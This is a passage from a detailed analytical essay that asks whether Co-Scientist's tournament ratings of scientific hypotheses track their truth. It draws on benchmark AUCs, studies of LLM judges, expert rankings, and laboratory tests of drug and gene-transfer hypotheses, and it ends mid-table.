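On the remaining 114 or so questions, refinement did not change whether the answer was correct, yet the refined answer still ranked higher. It may have been better in other ways, with a fuller explanation or fewer gaps in the reasoning. The judge ranked a refined answer first on 134 of 150 questions (89 per cent), but the net gain in correct answers was only 6 of those 134 (4.5 per cent). If the same holds for the rating curves, most of a rise in rating could come from changes that don't affect whether the central claim is true.

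### Rediscovering recent findings

Gottweis and colleagues built a second benchmark that is closer to research than multiple-choice questions are. They took 200 papers from bioRxiv, a website where biologists post papers before peer review. All of them appeared after the model's training data ended. The system had to come up with each paper's hypothesis without seeing it, and the researchers filtered its search results to keep the answer out.

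For this set, they report a quality score from 1 to 10. Refinement raised the average score of the best hypothesis from 4.7 to 5.6. The interval for the gain is 0.05 to 1.7 points, which barely excludes zero. They describe the score as an automatic evaluation, so a model presumably assigned it by comparing each hypothesis with the published one. A hypothesis with a low score could still be true, since a paper reports one finding and a different idea about the same question could also be correct. The figure averages only the best scores, so it would also rise somewhat by chance if there were more refined hypotheses than original ones.

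The same experiments show how well the system's own reviews identify correct hypotheses. Review scores are separate from Elo ratings, and the judge has instructions to ignore them. A rating could be more accurate than a review score because it combines many verdicts, or less accurate if those verdicts share a bias. Gottweis and colleagues do not report how well Elo ratings identify the correct hypotheses on the bioRxiv set, which would be the most informative number.

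For review scores, they report the AUC, the probability that a random correct hypothesis scores above a random incorrect one. They compared standard reviews with "recurrent" reviews, in which the reviewer is also given the Meta-review agent's advice. On 1,680 GPQA answers, the advice raised the AUC from 0.629 to 0.634. On 600 hypotheses for the bioRxiv papers, the advice raised the AUC from 0.521 to 0.597 and the correlation between review score and quality score from 0.101 to 0.226. If these are ordinary linear correlations, review scores account for about 1 per cent of the variation in quality scores without the advice and about 5 per cent with it.

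An AUC of 0.5 is chance. With 600 hypotheses, the standard error of an AUC near chance is at least 0.024, and larger if correct hypotheses were rare, so 0.521 can't be distinguished from guessing. The AUC of 0.597 is probably better than chance. The GPQA improvement of 0.005 is too small to mean much without a confidence interval.

These figures may understate how well the reviews can separate good ideas from bad ones. The comparison uses only ideas that received both kinds of review, and recurrent reviews go to promising, top-ranked ideas. The obviously bad ideas had mostly dropped out by then, and the rest are harder to tell apart. The AUC might well be higher over the full range of hypotheses, but a scientist who reads the top of the list has to choose among these more similar ideas.

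Search did little to help the reviewer tell correct answers from wrong ones. On GPQA, where some answers are wrong, adding search raised the AUC only from 0.643 to 0.651. When the reviewer read the true hypotheses from the published papers, its average score for correctness rose from 7.4 out of 10 without search to 8.46 with it. But the search had no date limit, so it could find the papers themselves. Every hypothesis in that test was also true, so a reviewer that gave 8.46 to everything would have done equally well.

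### From an AUC to a list of true hypotheses

An AUC of 0.597 is easier to interpret if we estimate how many hypotheses at the top of a list would be true.

Suppose that 10 per cent of hypotheses are true, and that scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for false hypotheses and on d for true ones. The difference between the scores of a random true hypothesis and a random false one then has mean d and standard deviation √2, so

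AUC = Φ(d/√2), and therefore d = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUC)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For an AUC of 0.597, d is 0.35. The two distributions overlap almost completely.

To select the top 1 per cent, we need the cutoff t at which

0.1 × [1 − Φ(t − d)] + 0.9 × [1 − Φ(t)] = 0.01

The first term is the share of all hypotheses that are true and above the cutoff, and the second is the share that are false and above it, so precision is the first term divided by 0.01. With d at 0.35, t is about 2.38. Out of 10,000 hypotheses, 1,000 are true. About 21 of those pass the cutoff, along with about 79 of the 9,000 false ones, which gives a precision of 21 per cent.

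| AUC | True hypotheses in the top 1% | True hypotheses in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.521 | 12% | 11% |
| 0.597 | 21% | 16% |
| 0.634 | 27% | 19% |
| 0.710 | 43% | 27% |
| 0.900 | 92% | 56% |

An AUC of 0.521 would barely reduce the number of experiments a laboratory needs to find one true hypothesis. An AUC of 0.597 would reduce it from ten to about five, which saves a lot of time if each experiment takes months, although four in five of the selected hypotheses would still be false.

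These percentages depend on the assumptions, especially in the top 1 per cent, where a small departure from the normal curve can change the result a great deal. Review scores on a ten-point scale also produce many ties, so it may be impossible in practice to pick out a top 1 per cent. The row for 0.634 uses a figure from exam questions, and applying it to open hypotheses assumes that a model identifies a true hypothesis as easily as a correct exam answer.

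### Exam answers and open hypotheses

That assumption is doubtful because a language model can judge two answers to a GPQA question by solving the question itself. It can reason from facts in textbooks and papers, then choose the answer that matches its own, so its verdict should be about as reliable as its ability to solve the question. But careful reasoning was not enough to choose between the two ALS hypotheses, because nobody had done the experiment that would settle it.

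The multiple-choice format also helps, because exactly one of the four options is correct and the model can find it by eliminating the others. In a tournament of hypotheses, every match has a winner even though all the candidates may be false.

A model's first guess is also more useful on an exam than in a search for new hypotheses. If Gemini usually answers a question correctly, a judge built on Gemini will usually favour the correct answer. But a scientist who asks for a new hypothesis wants one that others in the field have not thought of, and a judge that leans toward the expected answer has no particular advantage in recognising it.

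A correct answer may reflect less understanding than it seems to. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They looked for correct answers reached by an invalid shortcut, such as recalling a plausible formula and checking only that it fits the data. Among answers that counted as correct, the share with such shortcuts ranged from 8.2 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1 per cent for the much older GPT-4.1. A panel of language models classified the solutions. It agreed with human experts on about three quarters of a test sample and missed more shortcuts than it wrongly flagged, so the true shares are probably higher.

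Ren and colleagues did not test GPQA, and they count eliminating stated options as legitimate, so their percentages do not apply here. Their distinction still matters for hypotheses. An examiner with an answer key gives credit for a lucky guess, but a judge without one can assess only the reasoning, and a proposal with a guessed mechanism can look much like one backed by a sound argument.

### Judges tested on published hypotheses

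Other researchers have tested language models on hypotheses whose outcomes they could look up. In *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026) used 1,323 papers from 12 disciplines. For each paper, they gave a model the background, the research question and 16 candidate hypotheses, one from the paper and 15 plausible but incorrect alternatives. When asked to rank the five most plausible, OpenAI's GPT-5 put the paper's own hypothesis first for 16.6 per cent of the papers, compared with 6.25 per cent expected by chance.

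Rajwal and colleagues then ranked the hypotheses without asking a model to judge them. A language model assigns a probability, p, to each successive word or piece of a word in a text. For each candidate, they calculated the average of −log p over the hypothesis, given the background and the question, and ranked the candidate with the lowest average first. Avariant used the model's raw outputs before their conversion into probabilities. Across seven small and medium-sized open models and both variants, the real hypothesis came first 33.0 per cent of the time. The best combination, which used a model with only a billion parameters, reached 53.1 per cent, but this is the highest of 14 results and so probably overstates the method's accuracy.

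Their figure for pairwise comparisons understates how well GPT-5 did. They report that it placed the real hypothesis above a rival only 37.4 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected from chance. But GPT-5 named only five candidates, and the calculation treats the real hypothesis as last whenever it was not among them, which happened for 58.3 per cent of papers. If we instead place the real hypothesis in the middle of the 11 unnamed candidates in those cases, the figure rises to about 57 per cent, slightly above chance.

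Judging in Co-Scientist is easier than the task GPT-5 was given, because the judge compares two hypotheses at a time and has reviews to draw on. The test also used only one prompt. Rajwal and colleagues acknowledge that the likelihood method may have succeeded partly because of style, since experts wrote the real hypotheses and the alternatives may be less fluent. Still, if a model's probabilities contain more information about the right hypothesis than its stated ranking does, some of that information is missing from its verdicts and therefore from the ratings.

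*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) measured the impact of ideas rather than their correctness. Jiang had a language model write 200 ideas for AI research using only literature from before June 2023, then searched 27,589 papers from the following 30 months for close matches. Each idea's score was the impact of its highest-impact match, based on citations and acceptance at a leading conference. Ideas with no match scored zero. A different language model rated the same ideas for novelty, feasibility, expected impact and overall quality.

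For the 100 ideas written with a literature search, later impact correlated negatively with judged novelty (−0.29) and judged impact (−0.22), and positively with judged feasibility (0.25). Judged overall quality had no significant relation to later impact. For the other 100, written without a search, none of the correlations was significant. The model gave the two groups almost the same overall quality score, 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10, although 81 per cent of the first group matched a later paper and only 42 per cent of the second did.

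Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, cite the negative correlation as a reason to distrust judged novelty. It is weaker evidence than it first appears, because an idea scores well in Jiang's test by resembling papers that other people went on to write. An original idea that nobody pursued would score zero. The measure therefore almost guarantees some negative correlation with novelty, a bias Jiang acknowledges. The result for judged impact is harder to dismiss, because the model was asked to predict impact. Jiang's examples suggest that the model gave high marks to grand, vague proposals and lower marks to specific technical ideas that later appeared in print.

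### Predicting the results of experiments

The most favourable evidence comes from machine learning, where researchers can run an experiment and measure the result within hours. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) collected 269 ideas for changing a program on eight prediction tasks, such as identifying dog breeds from photographs. They ran every idea and recorded how the program's score changed. They gave five current models each idea and the code, but not the result, and asked them to predict the new score.

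Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the five models. Its predictions accounted for about half the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.49). That is a correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.226 for Co-Scientist's better reviews on the bioRxiv set, though the tasks are very different and the models are much newer. Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt for 82 per cent of the ideas, and the weakest model did so for 69 per cent. Bansal and colleagues had asked for half the ideas to make the program worse, which may have made the direction easier to predict than in a tournament where every entry is an attempt at improvement.

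They also found no sign that models favoured their own ideas, which eases the worry that Gemini favours its own hypotheses when it judges them in Co-Scientist. More test-time compute also made the predictions better. When they raised reasoning from the lowest setting to the highest, R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra, but the two weakest models did not benefit. So using more compute on each verdict can make a judge more accurate, at least with strong models and in this field.

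However, accuracy varied widely by task. GPT-6 Astra had an R² of 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another. A judge's accuracy on one kind of question, such as GPQA, is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do on the next research goal.

Yang and Shi found strong results on a narrower problem. They used two public tables that record the performance of thousands of machine-learning set-ups, which let them check any claim about how two design choices interact. One table covers 1,740 such claims, of which 198, or 11 per cent, are true. Language models rated the probability of every claim without being shown the table, and the AUC of these ratings ranged from 0.71 to 0.95 across the models and the two tables. With a similar share of true hypotheses, the calculation above gives 43 per cent precision in the top 1 per cent for an AUC of 0.71, and more than 92 per cent for an AUC of 0.95. However,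 Yang and Shi could not rule out that the models had seen the tables during training. The list of claims was also fixed, so no system was optimising its hypotheses to get higher ratings from the models.

Training on outcomes can help too. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) set up a task much like a match, in which a model reads two research ideas and predicts which will do better on a benchmark, and its answer is checked against experimental results. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed frontier models at this task after training on past results. Co-Scientist's tournament gives its judge no feedback on whether its earlier verdicts were right.

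Results from the natural sciences, where Gottweis and colleagues mostly apply the system, are much less encouraging. *SciPredict* (2026) tested models on the outcomes of 405 recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. The models were right about 20 per cent of the time, whether they expressed high or low confidence. Human experts were right about 5 per cent of the time on outcomes they considered unpredictable without an experiment, and about 80 per cent of the time on those they considered predictable. The newest models may do better, as they do in machine learning. But the experts' advantage was largely that they knew when to trust their own judgement. A tournament has no equivalent, because the judge must choose one of two hypotheses even when it cannot tell which is true, and that choice affects the ratings as much as any other.

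## Do experts prefer what the tournament prefers?

Most research goals have no known answers to check hypotheses against, and testing a single hypothesis in the laboratory can take months. Gottweis and colleagues also asked experts, which is quicker. But an expert reading a proposal has no more experimental results than the judge does. Expert preference is therefore another proxy, and whether the judge prefers what experts prefer is a separate question from whether the hypotheses experts prefer turn out to be true.

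A yes to both would still not settle whether the judge prefers true hypotheses. Suppose the judge's scores have a correlation of a with the experts' scores, and the experts' scores have a correlation of b with the results. The correlation c between the judge's scores and the results can then lie anywhere in the range

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) ≤ c ≤ ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With a at 0.8 and b at 0.5, c could be anything from −0.12 to 0.92. c is certain to be positive only if a² + b² is greater than 1. If the judge's scores add no information about the results beyond what the experts' scores provide, c equals ab, which is 0.4 here.

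### Eleven goals, ranked by the people who set them

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026), the version that *Nature* published, describes a blinded study of 11 of the 15 expert-written goals. The experts who had set the goals compared the outputs of four systems: Co-Scientist, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and OpenAI's o1. They ranked the outputs from 1 (most preferred) to 4 and rated each for novelty and impact on a scale from 1 to 5. Co-Scientist did best on all three measures, averaging 2.36 for rank, 3.64 for novelty and 3.09 for impact.

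An expert who ranked four outputs at random would give each system an average rank of 2.5. The variance of a random rank from 1 to 4 is (4² − 1)/12, or 1.25, so the standard error of the average over 11 goals is √(1.25/11), or about 0.34. Co-Scientist's average of 2.36 is only about 0.4 standard errors better than chance. A system with no advantage would do at least this well about 40 per cent of the time.

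Co-Scientist's average rank of 2.36 also implies that the other three systems were close behind, assuming that one expert ranked the four systems for each goal and allowed no ties. Co-Scientist's ranks over the 11 goals added up to 26. The four ranks for each goal add up to 10, so the total is 110, which leaves 84 for the other three systems. Co-Scientist came first overall, so each of the others had at least 27, and none could have had more than 30. Their average ranks were therefore all between 2.45 and 2.73. If experts had ranked the four systems at random, the best average would be expected to be about 2.1, which is better than Co-Scientist's 2.36.

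In these rankings, Co-Scientist's output beat a rival's in 18 of 33 pairings, or 55 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of about 32 Elo points on the tournament's scale. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 130 points behind to 200 points ahead, so the study is compatible with experts having no preference, but also with a fairly strong one. Co-Scientist would have needed an average rank of about 1.84 for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

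Even 11 goals may overstate the evidence. Seven people wrote the original 15 goals, so at least one expert must have rated multiple goals, and one person's tastes could have affected several results. Having experts rate outputs for their own goals has advantages, since they know what would be useful and probably know the literature. But each expert had written a "best guess" answer, and may have favoured outputs that resembled it. A second rater for each goal would have shown how much the ranking depended on the individual expert.

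Experts, like the judge, can probably assess novelty more reliably than impact. The instructions defined novelty as whether the hypothesis had been published before, as far as the expert knew. The average impact rating was 3.09, close to the middle of the scale.

Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge these limits in their text, where they describe the ratings as subjective assessments, not ground truth, and say that the evaluations are too small for "any reliable conclusions". They are more confident in the caption to their chart, which says that Co-Scientist "consistently achieved the highest expert ratings". Its ranks add up to 26, so it can have come first on at most six of the 11 goals. The chart also shows the expert results with probable errors, which should contain the true value only half the time, while the rating curves beside them have 95 per cent confidence intervals. A probable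 error is about a third as long, so a reader who compares the two could easily think the expert results are more precise than they are.

### What the agreement with Elo covers

Gottweis and colleagues say that the experts' preferences appear to agree with the Elo ratings. They base this on a comparison of two charts and give no correlation coefficient. Only four systems appear in both charts, so experts who ranked them at random would have had a one in four chance of picking the same top system as the tournament. The order of the other three provides almost no further evidence, because their average ranks differ by at most 0.27 and the standard error of such a difference is about 0.55.

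A larger study of the same kind would still not test whether experts prefer a system's later hypotheses to its earlier ones, which is the comparison the rating curves make. The experts compared Co-Scientist with other systems. Co-Scientist searches the literature and reviews its hypotheses before they compete, so both the judge and the experts might prefer its hypotheses to o1's, even if those from the last tenth of a run were no better than those from the first. The study doesn't show whether an expert would prefer a hypothesis rated 1400 to one rated 1250 from the same run.

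In the 2025 version, Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge under one of their rating charts that the rating may favour attributes that do not match scientists' preferences, quality or accuracy. The expert study could have tested this by having the same experts rank an early, a middle and a late hypothesis for each goal. Eleven goals would have been too few to settle whether experts' preferences match the ratings, but the rankings would have provided direct evidence.

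### Four more language models as judges

Gottweis and colleagues also had four language models rank the outputs of the same four systems: OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-preview, Gemini 2.0 Pro and a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. In the *Nature* version, which covers all 15 goals, every model ranked Co-Scientist first. The 2025 version covers 11 goals, and its text lists only three of the models as ranking Co-Scientist first, leaving out Flash Thinking. If the four additional goals are the only difference between the versions, they changed one model's first choice, which suggests that its preference was slight.

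The panel weakens the objection that Co-Scientist's high ratings reflect little more than a good fit to its own judge. The OpenAI models also preferred Co-Scientist, even though they had no part in the run and one of the alternatives was OpenAI's own o1. At least some of Co-Scientist's lead therefore remains when other models judge, including models from a different family.

The evidence that the lead carries over to people is much weaker. Gottweis and colleagues call the panel's rankings "highly concordant" with those of the human experts, but the experts' rankings were so close to chance that they showed little preference for the panel to match. Language models are trained on much of the same text and may share biases, such as toward detail or a confident account of a mechanism, so the four judges' rankings may not be independent evidence.

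### What oncologists thought of 78 proposals

Gottweis and colleagues ran a larger expert review in cancer medicine. They had Co-Scientist propose new uses for approved drugs and write up each proposal as a Specific Aims page, the summary that opens a grant application to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Nine haematologists and oncologists, in two groups, reviewed 78 of these pages against 15 criteria adapted from NIH grant reviews, covering the importance of the research and the rigour and feasibility of the approach. On most criteria, most answers were "agree" or "strongly agree".

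The 2025 version had six reviewers, and the addition of a second group made it possible to check whether the ratings were consistent. The Spearman correlation between the two groups' ratings was 0.745, where 1 would mean that both groups ranked everything in the same order. So oncologists at one hospital largely agreed about what a good proposal looks like.

But the proposals had already passed several filters. An oncologist removed those that seemed clinically implausible, for instance because the drug was too toxic or its mechanism did not fit the tumour. Pamidronate was among those removed. Patients whose cancer has spread to the bone do better on it, but mainly because it prevents fractures, not because it acts on the cancer. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that this screening may explain part of the favourable response. The 2025 version also describes an earlier filter, which sent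 experts only the drug and cancer pairs that the system's own review had scored at least 4 out of 5.

The oncologists therefore rated only the proposals that survived filtering, and they had none from human researchers or other systems to compare them with. Because the filter on review scores removed the proposals the system had scored poorly, the ratings also can't show whether the oncologists agreed with the system about which proposals were bad.

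To evaluate the tournament, we would need the correlation between the oncologists' ratings and the system's ratings of the same proposals. The reported 0.745 measures agreement among the oncologists. That agreement was high enough to make a useful test possible, since disagreement among the oncologists would have limited the system's correlation with one group's ratings only to about 0.86, the square root of 0.745. With 78 proposals, a true correlation of 0.3 would have reached statistical significance about three times in four.

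### Disagreement about novelty

In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) compared experts with language-model judges on research questions, which come before hypotheses. They used language models to reconstruct the questions behind 746 well-cited computer science papers. For each paper, six models read the earlier work it had built on and each wrote five questions. In 50 cases, two experts and two language-model judges compared the paper's reconstructed question with the best of the five from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and decided which was less obvious. The experts did not know which question came from GPT-5.5.

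| Rater | Preferred the authors' question | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

The two experts gave the same verdict in 60 per cent of cases and the two judges in 52 per cent, but an expert and a judge agreed in only 22 to 40 per cent. The experts and judges differed mainly in their overall leaning, and raters who lean in opposite directions will seldom agree, even if neither considers the individual question. From the percentages in the table, Expert 1 and Gemini would have agreed in about 19 per cent of cases by chance, and they actually agreed in 22 per cent. The two experts would have agreed in about 49 per cent by chance, compared with the actual 60, so even they agreed only modestly about which questions were less obvious.

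The judges' preference for GPT-5.5's questions is also somewhat weaker than it appears in the table, because each judge compared one question from the authors with whichever of GPT-5.5's five it scored highest. If all six questions were equally good and there were no ties, the best of the five would win five times in six, or 83 per cent of the time, almost exactly Gemini's figure. Having five chances does not fully explain the result, though. Qwen3-30B, a much smaller model, had the same five chances and won only 39.5 per cent of the time over the full set of questions with Gemini as judge, compared with 79.3 per cent for GPT-5.5. The experts also saw the best of GPT-5.5's questions, but they still chose the authors' question more often, although for Expert 2 the margin of 28 cases to 19 could be chance.

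When the judges scored each question separately, both rated GPT-5.5's best question above the authors' in 27.2 per cent of cases. When they saw the questions together, this rose to 49.1 per cent, mostly because there were fewer ties. Co-Scientist's matches also compare hypotheses side by side and do not allow draws, so a judge's slight bias can decide many close matches.

The other result concerns the judge's prompt. The experts complained that many of the model's questions were narrow and stayed too close to one background paper. When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked Gemini about this specifically, it gave GPT-5.5's questions an average of 1.35 and the authors' questions 0.47, on a scale from 0 (best) to 3 (worst). Gemini could evidently detect the fault, but this did little to lower the novelty scores it gave. A tournament judge may likewise overlook a weakness that its prompt does not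 mention, and then the ratings would not reflect it.

A general preference for model-written questions could add to Co-Scientist's lead over the experts' best guesses. It would matter less within a Co-Scientist run, where a model normally wrote every hypothesis.

Other results on how much experts and judges disagree are mixed. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) also finds that language models rate AI-generated ideas as more novel than human ones. When the models rate ideas one at a time, most of their scores fall in the upper middle of the scale, while experts will give weak ideas low scores. Pairwise comparison works better, which supports the choice of a tournament, but the models' scores for matching experts are still only 0.53 to 0.61, and their preferences change when a question is reworded without changing its logic.

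Agreement was higher in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026). A language model trained to predict citation impact agreed with human annotators in 46 of 60 comparisons (77 per cent), and GPT-5.1 agreed with them about originality in 72 per cent. There were only two annotators, and the margin of error is more than 10 percentage points either way. These percentages should also be compared with the agreement expected by chance. If the annotators and the judge each preferred the same source of ideas 80 per cent of the time, they would agree in 68 per cent of comparisons even if their choices were otherwise independent.

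### What happened to the ideas experts liked

To answer the second question, whether experts prefer ideas that work, someone has to carry out the ideas whether or not they look promising. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) arranged this for language model research in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They took ideas from an earlier study, in which expert reviewers had scored proposals by human researchers and by a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea within that person's chosen topics. Nineteen ideas came from humans and 24 from the AI system. The recruits spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change experimental details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

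| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Before the experiments, experts gave the AI ideas significantly higher scores on every measure. Afterwards, the human ideas had higher average scores, although with so few projects these differences were not significant. Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas on all four measures. An expert preference for one source of proposals can therefore disappear once people have tried the proposals. The study of 11 research goals measured expert preferences before any experiment.

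The individual scores were not much better as predictions. For AI ideas, scores before and after correlated at −0.09 for overall quality, 0.17 for effectiveness and −0.32 for excitement. For human ideas, the correlations were 0.16, 0.02 and 0.21. With only 24 AI ideas and 19 human ideas, the standard errors are a little over 0.2, so none of these correlations is clearly different from zero, and most are compatible with a true correlation of 0.3. Disagreement between reviewers also pushes such correlations toward zero. If 0.17 were the true value for effectiveness, a judge whose scores correlated at 0.8 with the experts' scores, and contained no useful information beyond them, would correlate with effectiveness at only about 0.14.

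Part of the explanation is that the first reviewers often assumed the method would work. One wrote that an AI idea's value was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". The later reviewers could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that few of the first reviewers had mentioned. Some proposals were too ambitious for a short project. One AI idea had excited reviewers because it involved native speakers of several languages, but the researcher who carried it out replaced them with a language-model judge to save time and money. Human evaluations in five other AI ideas were replaced in the same way. Removing all six ideas from the analysis did not change the conclusions.

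The study has limits that affect how far it applies to Co-Scientist. All the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, and the AI ideas came from a model that is now very old. Newer systems may write proposals that hold up better when tested. The scores given after the experiments are also opinions, though the people who gave them had seen the results. The experts' difficulty in predicting results is less likely to have changed with newer models, because it also appeared with ideas that human researchers wrote.

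## What the laboratory results say about the ratings

Besides asking experts for their opinions, scientists have tested a few of Co-Scientist's hypotheses on cells and bacteria, and some held up. If quality means truth, Premise 3 requires higher-rated hypotheses to hold up more often than lower-rated ones. The published experiments provide very little evidence on whether they do, because of how people chose which hypotheses to test.

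### Drugs for leukaemia

Gottweis and colleagues used the system to look for potential drugs against acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), a fast-growing cancer of the blood and bone marrow. Experts chose five of the 30 top-ranked drugs and tested them on leukaemia cells grown in the laboratory. Three inhibited the cells' growth. Of three further candidates that the researchers considered novel for AML, only KIRA6 worked. It blocks a protein that helps cells cope with misfolded proteins. The researchers also tested seven drug combinations for synergy, a combined effect greater than the drugs' separate effects would predict. The results were mixed across two cell lines.

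The success rates are very uncertain because so few candidates were tested. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 15 to 95 per cent for three successes out of five, and 1 to 91 per cent for one out of three. The data therefore can't show whether the novel candidates fail more often than the others. That would be useful to know, because a drug with earlier evidence behind it is a safer suggestion but a less valuable one.

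It is also unclear how many drugs chosen without the system's help would have worked. Many drugs slow the growth of cultured cancer cells if the dose is high enough. If a drug picked at random had a 10 per cent chance of working in this test, at least three out of five would work by luck less than 1 per cent of the time. If the chance were 40 per cent, this would happen about a third of the time.

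*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), which reviews systems of this kind, treats the results as evidence for the tested hypotheses but not for clinical efficacy. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) similarly asks "which level of claim the validation supports". The laboratory tests here support the claim that a drug slows certain cells in a dish. The hypothesis usually also includes an explanation of why the drug should work, but a drug can slow cells for some other reason. A successful test can therefore support the recommendation without confirming the mechanism, although the judge rated a text that contained both.

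### Drugs for liver fibrosis

Liver fibrosis is the build-up of scar tissue in the liver. Gary Peltz, whose laboratory studies it, asked Co-Scientist which existing drugs might treat it. The system proposed targeting three types of protein that influence which genes are active: HDACs, BRD4 and DNMT1. Guan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, tested 25 drugs on organoids, small clusters of several types of human liver cell. Drugs against HDACs and BRD4 reduced fibrosis. Those against DNMT1 did not, and one was too toxic to the organoids to study further, according to PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*.

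The work did include a comparison with human choices. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that Peltz picked two candidates himself and neither helped, whereas two of the system's three did. If two of the five candidates were going to work regardless of who picked them, and the system was no better than Peltz at choosing, both would be among its three picks 30 per cent of the time, so the comparison is encouraging but weak evidence that the system chose better.

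Peltz picked targets that featured prominently in the fibrosis literature, so the experiment compared the system's choices with a sensible rule of thumb, favoring targets with strong published support. An expert trying to find an overlooked drug might not follow that rule. Three drugs that researchers had already characterized as anti-fibrotic also worked in the organoids, so people had evidently found effective candidates before, even though Peltz's two failed.

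The success rate also depends on what counts as one attempt. Google DeepMind's account has five drugs, while Guan and colleagues tested 25. The two-in-three figure probably counts target types. Guan and colleagues report that two of the drugs the system recommended had significant anti-fibrotic activity, and PsyPost refers to more than one DNMT1 inhibitor that failed. The success rate per drug was therefore probably no higher than one in two.

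The result is more impressive as evidence of novelty. One of the successful drugs was vorinostat, an HDAC inhibitor that doctors already use against a type of lymphoma. Peltz searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and found more than 180,000 papers on liver fibrosis. Only seven mentioned vorinostat, and only two of those directly investigated it as a treatment. The idea was not completely new, but few people in the field could have known of it.

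None of this compares one Co-Scientist hypothesis with another. Peltz asked for three suggestions and tested drugs based on those three. His experiment, like the expert rankings of four systems, compares Co-Scientist with another source of ideas. Its results would have been the same if the system's fortieth suggestion had been as good as its first.

### The bacterial gene-transfer hypothesis

The third case comes closest to testing the ranking. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London study small pieces of DNA that move between bacteria. These elements build their own protein shell but need a tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, to get into a new cell. The tail largely determines which bacteria a phage can enter. The team wanted to explain how the same elements came to be in many bacterial species. They had found in experiments that the elements can take tails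 from various phages, which lets them enter a wider range of bacteria.

Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, gave Co-Scientist the research question before the team had published its answer. The system's top-ranked hypothesis matched the finding. According to Slashdot's *Google's AI 'Co-Scientist' Solved a 10-Year Superbug Problem in Two Days*, the research had taken about ten years and the system took two days. These figures do not measure the same work, because much of the ten years must have gone into experiments, which the system did not have to do.

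People soon disagreed about how much of the answer the system had produced without help. When Penadés asked, Google said it did not have access to his unpublished research. But the system was given a 2023 paper by his team showing that these elements take tails from phages. In 2023, the researchers believed that an element could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it could also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Critics concluded that the system had been given nearly all the information it needed. It may even have reached the answer by overlooking the supposed same-cell limit that had held the researchers back.

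Penadés largely accepts the facts behind this criticism. He replies that "everything was already published, but in different bits", and that the system put the bits together. He also said, in remarks quoted in *sparks of original thought*, an online discussion of the case, that the system's four other hypotheses all made sense and that his team was now working on one it had never thought of. A commenter in the same discussion objected that the main hypothesis was still a synthesis of what the team had supplied.

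Both sides can be right, since combining scattered findings is a normal way to form a hypothesis. The supplied 2023 paper matters more for the ratings, because a judge that favoured the hypothesis closest to it would have put the same one first, even with no wider ability to recognise true hypotheses.

Even so, this is some evidence that the ranking is informative. If exactly one of the five hypotheses was true and their order was random, the true one would come first 20 per cent of the time. If a good judge would put it first 60 per cent of the time, that result is three times as probable with a good judge as with a random order. Someone who was 50 per cent confident that the judge was good should then be 75 per cent confident. The evidence would be stronger if the tournament had ranked many more than five distinct ideas.

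This calculation assumes that the researchers would have reported the case the same way if the true hypothesis had come fourth. If they would have published the case only when the true hypothesis came first, we can learn nothing from its position. The calculation also treats the other four hypotheses as false, although nobody had shown that they were. At best, this is a single result, on a question where the system had unusually helpful material to read.

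### Why successes at the top cannot show a slope

If ratings are informative, higher-rated hypotheses should succeed more often. Checking this requires results from hypotheses with different ratings. In the leukaemia study, the five drugs came from the 30 highest-ranked candidates, and nobody tested low-ranked candidates for comparison. In the fibrosis study, the laboratory worked from the three suggestions the system returned.

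In this invented example, a tournament ranks 90 drugs, and the table shows how many in each group of 30 would work if someone tested them all.

| Position in the ranking | Informative rating | Uninformative rating | Misleading rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 30 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Middle 30 | 9 | 18 | 21 |
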